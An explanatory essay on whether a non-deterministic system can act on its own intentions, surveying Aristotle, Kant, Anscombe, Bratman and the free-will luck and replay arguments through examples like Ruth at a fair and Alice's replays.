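# Spontaneity, chance and intention: can a non-deterministic system act on its own intentions?

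## What do "spontaneous", "undetermined", "accidental" and "intended" mean?

A non-deterministic system is one that could do more than one thing from exactly the same state. People and animals may be such systems, and many machines are in practice, because their makers build random steps into them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can act on its own intentions. The doubt is that if nothing about the system beforehand fixed which thing it would do, then perhaps the result was only chance and not the system's doing.

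Most of the discussion belongs to the debate about free will. Libertarians (in a non-political sense) hold that free action exists and requires more than one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely, or at least intentionally, even if only one future were possible. But the doubt extends beyond free will. People say that a cat knocked a book off a table even though they don't morally blame the cat. Philosophers call this attributable agency, meaning that an event is due to an agent and can rightly be called that agent's doing.

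In ordinary speech, "she did it at random" might mean that nobody could have predicted it, that nothing fixed it in advance, that nothing prompted it, or that she had no aim in doing it. An example helps to separate these meanings. Ruth is at a village fair and decides to throw a ball at a tin can on a post, and she throws it.

### Undetermined and unpredictable

A system is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. It is indeterministic if the same state and laws allow more than one. Unpredictability, unlike determinism and indeterminism, depends on what an observer knows. Behaviour is unpredictable when an observer cannot foresee it, and the reason may simply be that the observer knows too little.

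A pseudo-random number generator is determined, but most people can't predict its output. It uses a fixed rule to turn a starting number, called the seed, into a series that looks random. A simple generator might multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, this rule gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. Someone who sees only the output would struggle to guess the next number, but anyone who starts the rule again from 7 gets the same series.

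Conversely, a person of fixed habits may make choices that are predictable but undetermined. Suppose Ruth's uncle has had tea with his breakfast for thirty years, or about 11,000 breakfasts. Anyone can predict that he will have tea tomorrow. But if there was a one-in-a-million chance of coffee each morning, thirty years would most likely pass without coffee, even though his choice was undetermined every time. So we cannot tell whether behaviour is determined from how much it varies.

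### Accidents that serve a purpose

An accident is an event that no one intended, even if it serves someone's purpose. The classic treatment is in Aristotle's *Physics*, book II, chapters 4–6. In the usual retelling, a man goes to market on other business and runs into someone who owes him money. That story merges two of Aristotle's cases. The market comes from an argument he reports from people who denied that anything happens by chance. They said that a man who comes to market and finds someone he wanted to see came because he wished to buy something, so his coming has a cause. The money comes from Aristotle's own example, in which a man collecting contributions for a feast goes somewhere for another purpose and happens to get his money there, though he would have gone for the money if he had known.

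Aristotle accepts the deniers' point about causes but distinguishes two ways of being a cause. A builder's skill is the cause of a house in its own right. If the builder also plays the flute, a flute player is the cause of the house, but only incidentally. The collector's walk was likewise an incidental cause of his getting the money. He might have gone to see somebody, avoid somebody or watch a show, none of which has anything to do with contributions. Getting the money was the kind of result people do bring about on purpose, but he did not go there for it and did not usually get money there. When all of this holds, Aristotle says the man went "by chance".

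The accident did not require an undetermined event. The meeting would still have been an accident if the laws of nature had fixed every step of the man's walk, because what made it one was the relation between what he was after and what he got. When Aristotle contrasts chance with what happens "by necessity", he seems to be contrasting it with regularity rather than with determinism, since he groups necessity with what happens always or for the most part. Ruth would have an accident of the same kind if she missed the can and the ball brought down a wasps' nest that she had been meaning to get rid of.

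Aristotle's term "spontaneity" is broader than his "chance". He applies "chance" only to beings capable of deliberate intention, which in his view excludes children and lower animals as well as stones. He uses "spontaneity" for the rest. His examples are events that might have been for the sake of their results but were not: a horse wanders off and happens to be saved by doing so, a tripod falls and lands on its feet, ready to serve as a seat, and a stone drops and hits a man, as it might have done if someone had aimed it.

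### Two later senses of "spontaneous"

In *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant uses the word in a much stronger sense. "Absolute spontaneity" is the power of a cause to begin a series of events from itself, with no earlier cause determining it to do so. The phrase comes from the Third Antinomy, where Kant presents two opposed arguments, so neither is simply his own view.

The argument for such a power relies on a regress. If everything happens by laws of nature alone, each event needs an earlier event to produce it, which needs another before it, and the series of causes never reaches a beginning. Yet the law of nature itself requires a sufficient cause for whatever happens, and an endless series of causes that each depend on an earlier one never supplies it. Something must therefore start a series without an earlier cause.

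The opposing argument is that a spontaneous start would have no lawful connection with the state just before it, since otherwise it would be one more piece of nature. It would therefore be lawless, or "blind" in Kant's word, and a world with such gaps would no longer form a single connected experience. This resembles the modern worry about chance, which Peter van Inwagen later sharpened into the replay argument: if rerunning the same situation gives different acts, each act is a matter of chance.

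Biologists use "spontaneous" in a much weaker sense, for behaviour that starts within the animal without being triggered by a particular outside event. Ruth's behaviour is spontaneous in this sense when she tosses the ball from hand to hand while waiting her turn, because nothing has prompted her. Such behaviour may or may not be determined. When a clock wound last night strikes seven in an empty room, nothing outside it triggers the strike, but the state of the clockwork hours ago determined it. Conversely, a person who jumps at the click of a Geiger counter is responding to an outside event, but the radioactive decay behind the click was, as far as physicists can tell, undetermined.

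The biologist's sense of "spontaneous" is the useful one for describing behaviour, because an experimenter can check whether a cue was present but can't check for an absolute beginning in the same way.

### Intention

The modern discussion of intention starts from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which considers the concept "under three heads". People express intentions for the future, as when Ruth says, "I'm going to hit that can." They act intentionally, as when she throws the ball on purpose. And they act with a further intention, as when she throws it to win a prize for her niece. Anscombe thinks it implausible that the word has three meanings. In a passage that Holton's lecture notes, *Anscombe I*, quote at length, she suggests that the temptation to speak of different senses shows how little anyone understands the concept.

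Anscombe's test for intentional action is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person did not know she was doing it, or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a muscle as one falls asleep. "For no particular reason" is an answer to the question, if an uninformative one. Ruth's idle tossing of the ball can therefore be intentional even though she has no reason to give for it. But Anscombe adds that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no intentional action, which matters a good deal for creatures that act on whims.

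An action is also intentional only under some descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) uses the stock example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with the same blow. If Ruth's throw wakes a baby, she threw the ball on purpose and woke the baby by accident, in a single movement. An intentional action is thus something an agent does on purpose under some description.

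The most influential account of intention is Michael Bratman's, which starts from intentions about the future. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form such intentions when they could wait and decide at the time. He answers that thinking takes time, and that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. So they settle some questions early and stick with their answers.

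His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He then compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, on speed and cost. Prior intentions thus create problems for an agent to deliberate about later and limit the solutions the agent may consider. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to artificial agents with limited resources, in a design where plans reduce the amount of reasoning left to do.

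For the filter to work, intentions must last for a while. Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. A theatre-goer who finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if she would have chosen the piano concert across town had she compared the two again, because comparing them takes time and effort. An intention, then, is a state of being set on doing something, which guides action and settles, for a time, what to do. Whether it also requires that the future really be open is a separate question.

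In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do that thing. He imagines someone playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and guiding a missile at a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but sensibly tries for both because this raises the chance of hitting one. The player hits the first target by skill, and so, it seems, intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second. Holding both intentions while knowing that they could not both succeed would be irrational, and the player is not irrational. Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending something, but not always the thing one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*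 (2009) reports Hugh McCann's objection that this multiplies states that are nearly intentions, and mentions a simpler alternative, that the player does intend to hit both targets and the demand for consistency has exceptions.

This reflects a deeper disagreement about what intention is. Bratman, like most philosophers of action now, treats it as a state of mind that helps to explain action. Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional adds any extra feature to it, and her followers tend to see intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it. Both views allow that someone may fail to do what they intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can truly be crossing the road even if a car hits them at the first step. But the state-of-mind view makes it easier to ask whether chance came in before the intention or after it.

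In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Ruth's belief that the can is empty is about the can, and her fear of hitting the stallholder is about the stallholder, but neither is an intention to do anything. Showing that a system has states about the world therefore falls well short of showing that it intends anything. Confusingly, philosophers of action, including Bratman, also use "the intentionality of an action" to mean that someone did it on purpose.

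### Where chance can enter

Chance can enter at four places between Ruth's standing idle and the can's falling off its post.

1. Which options come to mind. The sun glints on the can and she thinks of throwing at it. Under a cloud she would have thought only of the raffle.
2. Which option she chooses. She has thought of both the can and the raffle, likes them equally well, and settles on the can.
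3. Whether she carries the intention out. She has settled on the can, and as she draws back her arm a muscle jerks and the ball drops at her feet.
4. Whether the movement has the intended result. Her arm does exactly what she meant it to do, and a gust of wind takes the ball.

"Chance" here can mean that an event was undetermined, or only that Ruth did not intend it. The gust may have been determined a week earlier and still be bad luck for her. Either kind of chance can occur at any of the four places.

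The first two places come before Ruth intends to throw at the can, but she may already have other intentions. If she has promised to meet a friend in five minutes, the thought of joining the long queue for the big wheel may occur to her at random, but her plan rules it out. Bratman's filter therefore operates between the first place and the second, screening out chance thoughts that conflict with her plans. The replay argument poses the greatest difficulty at the second place, because a different outcome there on a rerun would change what Ruth intends, as well as what results from it. Like Ruth, people who plan ahead must sometimes choose between conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, as Bratman notes.

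The line between the second place and the third can blur. Suppose a brass band strikes up, and Ruth thinks again and goes off to the raffle. She has formed a new intention, whereas the muscle jerk made her fail to carry out the one she had. On Bratman's account, people mostly reconsider or don't out of habit, without deliberating about whether to do so. It may be hard to tell from outside whether someone has changed their intention or failed to carry it out. The four places are also not always four separate moments. People can throw a ball or wave an arm intentionally without planning it beforehand, and John Searle calls what guides them then an "intention in action". If Ruth throws on impulse, choosing and starting to move may be one event.

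A count of outcomes also isn't enough to show where chance came in. Suppose Ruth throws a hundred times, starting in exactly the same state each time, and the can falls fifty times. Perhaps she aims at the can every time and the wind spoils half her throws. Or perhaps she aims at the can half the time and at a bottle well to one side the other half, and never misses. The chance that the can falls is the chance that she aims at it multiplied by the chance that she hits it when she does, which is 1 × 0.5 in the first case and 0.5 × 1 in the second. In the first case, Ruth has the same intention every time but fails to carry it out on half her throws. In the second, her intention varies, and she carries it out every time.

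## If an action was not determined, was it only chance?

The followers of Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, were the first people known to have based freedom on undetermined events. Epicurus held that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space. His school added that atoms occasionally swerve, very slightly and at no fixed place or time. The swerve does not appear in Epicurus's surviving writings, and the fullest account of its link with freedom comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, more than two hundred years later. Lucretius first uses the swerve to explain why objects exist, since atoms that only fell straight down would never collide. He then asks where living creatures could get their free will if every motion followed from an earlier one in a fixed order.

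Scholars still disagree about how the swerve would help. A swerve in the atoms of the mind may start each act of will, or swerves may only stop the past from fixing everything and leave the mind to choose. Suppose the first view is right, and Ruth throws the ball at the can because an atom swerved in her head. Neither she nor her wish to win a prize for her niece made the atom swerve, so the throw begins to look like something that happened to her. Cicero reports that the sceptic Carneades thought the Epicureans would have done better to drop the swerve and say that a voluntary movement of the mind is, by its own nature, in our power.

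Quantum mechanics revived the idea in the 1920s, when physicists such as Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton speculated about what it meant for free will. Masi (2023) recounts in *Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation* that Schrödinger and several later physicists replied with much the same objection, that random events in the brain would only make people act randomly.

### The dilemma

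In his textbook *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) pictures a decision as a fork in a road. Jane, for example, is deciding whether to confess or to go on deceiving people. Someone has free will, in his sense, if they are at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks.

Determinism appears to leave Jane only one possible course of action. According to van Inwagen's consequence argument, if determinism is true, everything Jane does follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before she was born. She has no say over either, so she has no say over what follows from them, including what she does now. Compatibilists reject the argument, often by denying that having no say over the past and the laws means having no say over everything that follows from them.

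Indeterminism gives Jane a second possible action but seems to take away her control over which one she takes. Everything about her up to the moment of decision is consistent with both confessing and keeping quiet. If she confesses, nothing about her beforehand made that happen, so it seems that nobody made it happen.

*Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?* (Anton, 2025) quotes a 1954 passage in which A. J. Ayer presents both sides of the dilemma. If it is an accident that a person chooses as they do, it is irrational to hold them responsible. If it is not an accident, the choice presumably has a causal explanation, and that leads back to determinism.

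Ayer uses "accident" differently from Aristotle. Aristotle's man went out on other business and happened to get money he had not set out to get, whereas Jane, if she confesses, achieves exactly what she intends. Ayer seems to mean only that no cause determined her choice, but he concludes that it was "merely a matter of chance" without showing that the two are the same.

He also assumes that a cause must guarantee its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* notes that the idea of causes that don't guarantee their effects became popular only in the twentieth century. Anscombe defended it in a 1971 lecture. If a person catches a disease from someone, the contact caused the illness, even if the same contact might have left the person healthy. In the same way, Jane's confession could be undetermined and still be caused by her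 remorse, even though she might have felt exactly the same remorse and kept quiet.

Many libertarians build on this with a view called event-causal libertarianism, on which the agent's own desires, beliefs and reasons cause a free act without guaranteeing it. Ruth's throw then differs from one that comes from a stray swerve, because her wish to win a prize helped to cause it. Other libertarians argue that if earlier events only give an act a certain probability, whether it happens is a matter of chance. They conclude that free acts have no causes at all. But it isn't clear why someone should have more control over an uncaused event than over one that her own reasons made likely.

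### The replay argument

Van Inwagen's replay argument applies to any account of where the indeterminism comes from. His example is Alice, who must choose between lying and telling the truth. Suppose a neighbour asks her whether her brother dented his car. She knows that he did, and she wants both to be honest and to protect him. The argument then runs like this:

1. Alice's choice is undetermined, and she tells the truth.
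2. God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute before she answered and lets it run forward again. He does this 1,000 times.
3. In 300 of the replays Alice tells the truth, and in 700 she lies. The proportion of truthful answers jumps about at first and then settles near 30 per cent.
4. The best explanation of the stable proportion is that at the start of every replay Alice has a 30 per cent probability of telling the truth.
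5. So whether she tells the truth in the next replay is a matter of chance.
6. The original run began from the same state as the replays, and it would have been no different if God had never replayed it. So whether she told the truth in the original run was a matter of chance too.
7. If it was a matter of chance, she did not do it freely.

The exact probabilities don't matter much. Van Inwagen's simplest case uses an even split, and a later version, which Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes, uses thirty per cent. He is still convinced that people have free will, so he thinks the case against it must contain a flaw that nobody has found, and he calls free will a mystery.

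The argument depends mostly on the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 gives a frequency and a probability that would explain it. Step 5 adds that the result is a matter of chance, in a sense that is supposed to exclude Alice's control. Van Inwagen supports this addition by appealing to an observer's reaction rather than by deriving it. He says that someone who had watched 726 replays and was waiting for the 727th would have an "inescapable impression" that the result would be due to chance.

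A stable frequency alone can't justify the impression of chance. Roughly the same share of a country's adults may marry each year, and nobody infers that the couples married by chance. Differences in people's lives and reasons can explain who marries, but Alice has the same life and the same reasons at the start of every replay, so no such differences can explain why her answers vary. The thought experiment is therefore disturbing because every replay starts from the same point, and the frequency mostly makes it vivid.

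Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, try to fill the gap. They ask why a probability of 0.3 should lead anyone to expect about 300 truthful answers in 1,000. They argue that it does so partly because nothing settles the individual answers in advance, and that the probability explains the overall proportion only if chance produces the particular results. If they are right, anyone who seriously accepts step 4 has also accepted step 5.

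Masi objects that a series can look random and still have a purpose. An encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key, though its sender means every part of it. The warning is fair, but it doesn't fit Alice's case. She can't plan her answers across replays the way a sender plans a message, because she starts each replay with no memory of the others.

### Must the proportion settle down?

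In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak replies to van Inwagen by attacking an earlier step that most critics had let pass, the claim that the proportion of truthful answers would settle at all. Van Inwagen bases this claim on the law of large numbers, according to which, if an event has the same probability in each of many independent trials, its frequency will very probably come close to that probability. The law applies to a coin because the coin already has a definite probability of landing heads. To apply it to Alice, van Inwagen has to assume that her telling the truth has a definite probability, which is what steps 3 and 4 were meant to establish.

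Buchak gives a series of answers in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. Lies make up 10 per cent of the answers after 10 replays, 91 per cent after 100, about 9 per cent after 1,000 and about 91 per cent after 10,000. The thought experiment's description doesn't make this series impossible or even unlikely, because "undetermined" doesn't by itself mean "has a probability".

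A libertarian could therefore agree that an act with a definite chance beforehand isn't free, but deny that free acts have such a chance. Buchak calls people who accept the first claim "chance-incompatibilists". She argues that physics may leave room for acts without a definite chance. Following Alan Hájek, she points out that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if someone makes a certain measurement, but perhaps no probability that anyone will make it. She admits that the position is harder to hold if a decision is just a small physical event of the kind physicists study. In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser replies that the thought experiment does support the premise she rejects. Müller and Briegel (2014), in *Stochastic libertarianism*, think that van Inwagen goes wrong by neglecting the timing of deliberation.

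Buchak's logical point seems right, but it helps the libertarian less than one might hope. Pruss (2022) distinguishes three results that observers of the replays might see. The proportion might settle somewhere between 0 and 1, all the choices might be the same, or the proportion might keep changing. If Alice told the truth every time, the observers would suspect that something had determined her answer. If the proportion wandered as in Buchak's series, it is hard to see why they should think that Alice had more control than if it had settled at 30 per cent. She would still begin each replay in the same state and sometimes do one thing and sometimes the other. (Observers can't rerun Alice, though they can rerun a language model from the same prompt as often as they like.)

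### Luck without probabilities

Alfred Mele's version of the luck objection doesn't rely on frequencies, so Buchak's reply doesn't answer it. It compares two possible worlds with the same laws and the same history up to the moment when Alice decides. In one she decides to tell the truth, and in the other to lie. Up to that moment she has the same character, abilities and thoughts in both, and has deliberated equally hard. Nothing about her explains why she told the truth rather than lied, so the difference between the worlds seems to be just a matter of luck.

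In the world where Alice told the truth, her wish to be honest explains why she did so. It doesn't explain why she told the truth rather than lied, because she had the same wish in the world where she lied. Likewise, her wish to protect her brother explains why she lied in that other world, but not why she lied rather than told the truth.

Event-causal libertarians hold that Alice's desires, beliefs and reasons cause her decision. Derk Pereboom's disappearing-agent objection is that these are all in place before she decides, yet they leave open whether she will lie or tell the truth. The event-causal libertarian can point to nothing further about Alice that settles which she does. So although she was present throughout the deliberation, she seems to play no part in settling its outcome. Pereboom concludes that she lacks the control she would need to deserve blame for lying or praise for telling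 the truth.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they consider free from cases where an openly random device settles what someone does. Most people would deny that the person exercises free will in those cases. Suppose a tiny die in Alice's brain settled whether she told the truth, and her desires had loaded it so that the truth came up three times in ten. Bernáth and Tőzsér report that event-causal libertarians would, in effect, accept that Alice could still act freely, provided that the right mental states caused the roll in the right way. Their opponents think that calling this kind of chance harmless doesn't solve the problem.

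### Trying to do both things

Robert Kane accepts the chance and tries to show that the agent can be responsible for the result anyway. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but also to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that she is making two efforts of will at once, one to choose each option, and that each hinders the other. The conflict causes activity in her brain that magnifies undetermined events in the neurons, so it is undetermined which effort will succeed.

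Kane compares her with a man who loses his temper and brings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it. Whether the glass breaks is undetermined. If it does break, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it, since he did what he was trying to do. Kane argues that the businesswoman also does something she was trying to do, whichever way she goes, so if she helps in 300 replays and walks on in 700, she succeeds in all 1,000.

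In the table example, chance comes between a movement and its result, when the man already has his intention. In the businesswoman's case, it affects the choice itself, which normally comes before the intention to act on it. By adding an effort to make each choice, Kane gives her an aim that exists before the chance event and that the choice can fulfil. This ingenious addition explains how an undetermined choice could be an achievement.

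But it also makes the businesswoman resemble the video-game player in Bratman's example, who tries to hit two targets while knowing that hitting both is impossible. The player has a good reason to try for both, since hitting either one would do, but the businesswoman isn't trying to make sure that she either helps or gets to her meeting. People who feel torn may not usually be trying to make two opposite choices at once.

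Even if they are, the luck objection still applies. In both of Mele's worlds, the businesswoman tries to choose to help and tries to choose to go on, but she makes no third effort to ensure that one of these succeeds. Kane grants that the indeterminism hinders each effort and so reduces her control over each option taken singly. But he holds that she is still responsible, because she succeeds, for her own reasons, at something she was trying to do. Pereboom thinks this isn't enough, because nothing about her settles which effort succeeds.

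### Torn decisions

Mark Balaguer doesn't need the double effort. He considers what he calls torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. In his example, Ralph has to decide whether to stay in his small home town or move to New York. Ralph feels that his reasons balance, and eventually he just decides to go.

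Suppose that no hidden bias in Ralph's brain and no outside influence made him pick New York over his home town. Balaguer argues that the absence of such causes gives Ralph control of the decision rather than removing it. The decision was a conscious event, and that event was Ralph's choosing. If nothing else made it come out as it did, then Ralph did it, and the missing causes are all things that would have taken the decision away from him. Balaguer regards it as an open scientific question whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way.

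Balaguer is right that indeterminism can remove rivals to Ralph's control over his decision. But a roulette ball may also be free of interference, and it doesn't control where it lands. Balaguer would answer that Ralph, unlike the ball, makes a conscious choice. On his view, control over a choice consists in making it for one's own reasons and without interference. Mele and Pereboom think something must also settle which choice one makes, but on Balaguer's view Ralph settles that by deciding.

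His account also covers fewer cases than a libertarian may want. If Ralph's reasons balance, we would expect replays to split roughly evenly. Alice, who lies in 700 of 1,000 replays, seems to lean towards lying, and most ordinary choices are probably more lopsided than hers.

### The agent as a cause

Some libertarians add what Pereboom finds missing. On the agent-causal view, Alice herself causes her decision, and her causing it doesn't reduce to its being caused by events inside her, such as her wanting or believing something. Her reasons incline her one way or the other, and she then uses a basic power to settle the matter.

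Timothy O'Connor, a leading defender of the view, allows that such an agent's choices have probabilities. In a passage that Bernáth and Tőzsér quote, he imagines a 0.8 probability that he will decide to join his students at the local pub. He writes that this "ensures nothing about what I will in fact do". He can resist the inclination or follow it. The probability measures how strongly he is inclined to go and predicts how often he would go if the same situation came up many times.

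Bernáth and Tőzsér argue that O'Connor can't both have a 0.8 probability of going to the pub and control whether he goes. If he settles whether he goes in each replay, he also settles the proportion of replays in which he goes, and the probability has nothing left to explain. They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, which can come out in four equally likely ways: two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, or two tails. One head and one tail is twice as likely as two heads because two of the four ways produce it. But counting the ways explains what to expect only if chance picks among them, not if somebody places the coins by hand.

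The point is clearer with larger numbers. If the probability is 0.8, about 95 per cent of series of 1,000 replays would contain between 775 and 825 visits to the pub. O'Connor's agent is free to go or stay in each replay and knows nothing of the others. If chance played no part, it would be remarkable for his separate free decisions to keep producing totals in that range.

Pereboom makes a similar argument against agent causation in the actual world. He grants that the view is coherent. But if physical laws give probabilities for the events that make up human actions, then agents' free choices would have to match those probabilities over the long run, and he thinks this would be too wild a coincidence to believe. Runyan (2018) replies that Pereboom assumes, without evidence, that the same probability applies on many occasions and that nothing the agent does on one occasion changes it on the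 next. Baker (2017) also argues that the objection fails against at least one agent-causal view. Runyan's reply has some force for ordinary life, where people learn from what they did last time, but it does not help with the replays, since God resets everything between them.

An agent-causal libertarian could follow Buchak and say that free acts have no definite probabilities. Bernáth and Tőzsér think that anyone who insists on this sort of control should do so. That would remove the coincidence, but Mele's two worlds would remain. Alice causes the decision to tell the truth in one and the decision to lie in the other, which raises the question of why she used her power one way rather than the other. Defenders answer that she did so for her reasons and that no further explanation is due. Agent causation thus gives Pereboom an agent who settles the matter, but its defenders treat her power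 to do so as basic and don't explain it in other terms.

### Chance and acting on purpose

Nearly all of these arguments are about freedom and responsibility. They usually conclude that Alice lacked the control she would need to be responsible for telling the truth. Van Inwagen hints at a stronger conclusion when he describes the case against indeterminism. In the passage that Peped quotes, he writes of an act that occurs by chance and adds, "if an event that occurs by chance can be called an act". This raises the possibility that Alice didn't act at all, in which case she can't have told the truth intentionally either. The stronger conclusion needs a separate argument.

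The replays don't support the stronger conclusion. In each of the 300 truthful ones, Alice knows what she is saying and means to say it. If someone asks why she told the neighbour, she can answer, "Because he had a right to know." In each of the other 700, she can answer, "To protect my brother." Anscombe's question "Why?" applies every time. Alice forms different intentions in different replays, but she carries out whichever one she forms. Her case is unlike Ruth's, where Ruth means to throw the ball and a muscle jerk makes her drop it. To get the stronger conclusion, van Inwagen would have to replace step 7 with the claim that nobody does something on purpose if it was a matter of chance whether she would do it, and all 1,000 replays look like counterexamples to that claim.

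Anton's defence of libertarianism works best as a point about intentional action. She isn't a libertarian, but she thinks the charge of randomness is unfair. She imagines a woman called Gwen whose uncle is on life support. If Gwen has it turned off now, she will inherit his money in time to ransom her kidnapped daughter. If she waits, her son can receive her uncle's heart, but the ransom will come too late. Anton calls a reason an "enough-reason" if the agent could act on it as things stand, even though it doesn't guarantee that she will. Gwen has an enough-reason for each option. Whichever child she saves, she does so on purpose and for a reason, even if nothing explains why she acted on that reason rather than the other.

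People can also make unlikely choices for a reason. In Anton's example, a student named Amber has a 0.75 probability of doing her philosophy reading and a 0.25 probability of watching television. If she watches television, she still does so because she wants to, even though she was more likely to read. Anton compares this with radioactive decay. Once a physicist has given the probability that an atom would decay, there may be nothing more to say about why it did, and few people complain that the explanation is defective.

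Anton goes further and argues that critics who demand a reason for acting on one reason rather than another are asking for one reason too many. Thomas Nagel had already made this demand. He allowed that reasons like Amber's could make either choice intelligible after the fact, but objected that they couldn't explain why a person made one choice rather than the other. Anton concedes that libertarians have no such explanation, but says they shouldn't want one.

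Her comparison with the atom shows that an event can have an explanation even though nothing determined it. But nobody thinks the atom controlled when it decayed, so having an explanation in terms of probabilities is not the same as having control. Unlike the atom, Amber wanted to watch television and acted on that wish, which is enough to make her watching intentional. Mele and Pereboom dispute whether it also gives her all the control that responsibility requires.

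Mele's objection also doesn't rule out intentional action, because people often do something on purpose without having a reason to do it rather than something else. A shopper who wants a tin of tomatoes takes the left of two identical tins. She has a reason to take a tin but no reason to choose the left one over the right, yet she doesn't take the left one by accident. Pereboom's objection is explicitly about the control that blame and praise require. He can allow that Alice's reasons help to cause what she does.

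Some undetermined events would undermine intentional action. Anton describes a woman who suddenly starts to dance the hokey pokey, surprising herself as much as anyone else. The dance is more like a spasm than an action, because it is unconnected to anything she wants or means to do. If undetermined behaviour were always like that, the stronger conclusion would follow. But it is the surprise and the missing connection that undermine intentional action here, and a deterministic fault in the brain could make her dance in exactly the same way.

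People often come to intend something without having decided to do it, and they can still act on that intention. Someone at a dull party may notice that she now means to leave, and she still leaves on purpose. A more careful critic might say that Alice told the truth intentionally but didn't intentionally decide to, because if nothing settled which intention she would form, perhaps it simply came to her. That may be so, but her case would then be like that of the woman at the party.

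It is less clear that every intention that arises this way is the agent's own. Suppose a surgeon had secretly fitted Alice with a device that randomly gave her an intention either to tell the neighbour the truth or to sell her house. She might then sell her house knowingly and with care, but many people would hesitate to call the intention hers. In van Inwagen's case, both of her possible intentions grow out of things she already cares about, honesty and her brother, and chance, if it plays any part, only affects which one she forms.

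## Does acting on an intention require an open future?

Suppose that determinism is true, and that it was already fixed a thousand years ago that Ruth would throw the ball. Many philosophers would conclude that she did not throw it freely. A few go further and conclude that she did not throw it at all. These philosophers, called agency incompatibilists, think that action requires an open future, so a deterministic world contains no actions by people or other animals. The worry about chance was instead that an open future might take away Ruth's control over her action.

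### Anscombe's argument from particles

Anscombe made a cautious version of this claim in 1971, in the same lecture where she argued that causes need not guarantee their effects. She thought human freedom requires some physical events to be undetermined, but added that being undetermined doesn't make an event free. She then suggested that the intentional behaviour of animals, even those that nobody calls free, might also be accompanied by what she called "physical haphazard". She gave no argument for this in the lecture. In *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, Mayr (2022) looks for one in her other writings and in the work of Helen Steward, the best-known agency incompatibilist, and rejects all the arguments he finds.

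Anscombe's main argument comes from a later paper, *The Causation of Action*. Suppose that strict laws fix how every particle in Ruth's body moves. Her arm consists of particles, so their earlier states fix how it moves, and her wish to win a prize seems to play no part in causing the movement. People could still say that she threw the ball because she wanted the prize, and they might be unable to manage without such talk, but the particles alone would cause the movement. Anscombe calls this mechanism.

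Mechanism troubled her even though she denied that an intention explains an action in the way that a cause, in the usual modern sense, explains its effect. As Mayr reads her, this is because she also thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and would not make the same movements without that knowledge. Perception plays a similar part in animals. People can see that a cat is crouching to catch a mouse because they can explain the crouch by the cat's having seen the mouse. If mechanism were true, seeing the mouse would make no difference to how the cat's body moved.

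Mayr replies that determinism about particles doesn't lead to mechanism. It requires the particles' earlier states to make the later ones necessary, but it doesn't specify how. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who proposed that properties of small parts can fuse into a property of the whole and stop existing separately. Humphreys thought quantum entanglement might be an example. The earlier states of the parts might make the fusion inevitable, and the fused state might then do the same for the next movement. The past would still determine everything the particles did, but it would do so partly through a state of the whole, which would be a real cause.

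A defender of Anscombe could restore mechanism by insisting that only particles can determine what particles do, but Mayr points out that this claim is separate from determinism. It would cause the same problem in an undetermined world. If the particles alone fixed the probability of everything they did next, Ruth's wish would still have no effect, even if the particles occasionally made an undetermined jump. Nobody has shown that brains contain anything like Humphreys's fused states, but Mayr only needs them to be possible, because Anscombe claimed that mechanism follows from determinism.

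### Settling what happens

Steward's argument, in her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), relies less on particles and more on what it is to act. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, reports it in four steps, which amount to this:

1. If everything is determined, the future is not open.
2. If some animals move themselves, the future is open.
3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. So not everything is determined.

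Steward holds that an agent settles questions about how its body will move. For example, Ruth's arm may or may not swing at noon, and she settles which by swinging it. But she can't settle a question that is already settled, and if determinism is true, the distant past settled whether her arm would swing. Ruth would then settle nothing when she moves, and in Steward's view something that never settles anything is not an agent.

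*Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), by Steward, explains the idea with a medieval distinction. Copper sulphate has the power to dissolve in water, but in the right conditions it can't do anything else. Duns Scotus called this a one-way power. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, because she could also leave it where it is in exactly the same conditions. When water and oxygen rust a piece of iron, we could equally say that the iron acts on them, because none of the three could have done otherwise. Steward thinks people borrow the word "act" from animals when they apply it to such things.

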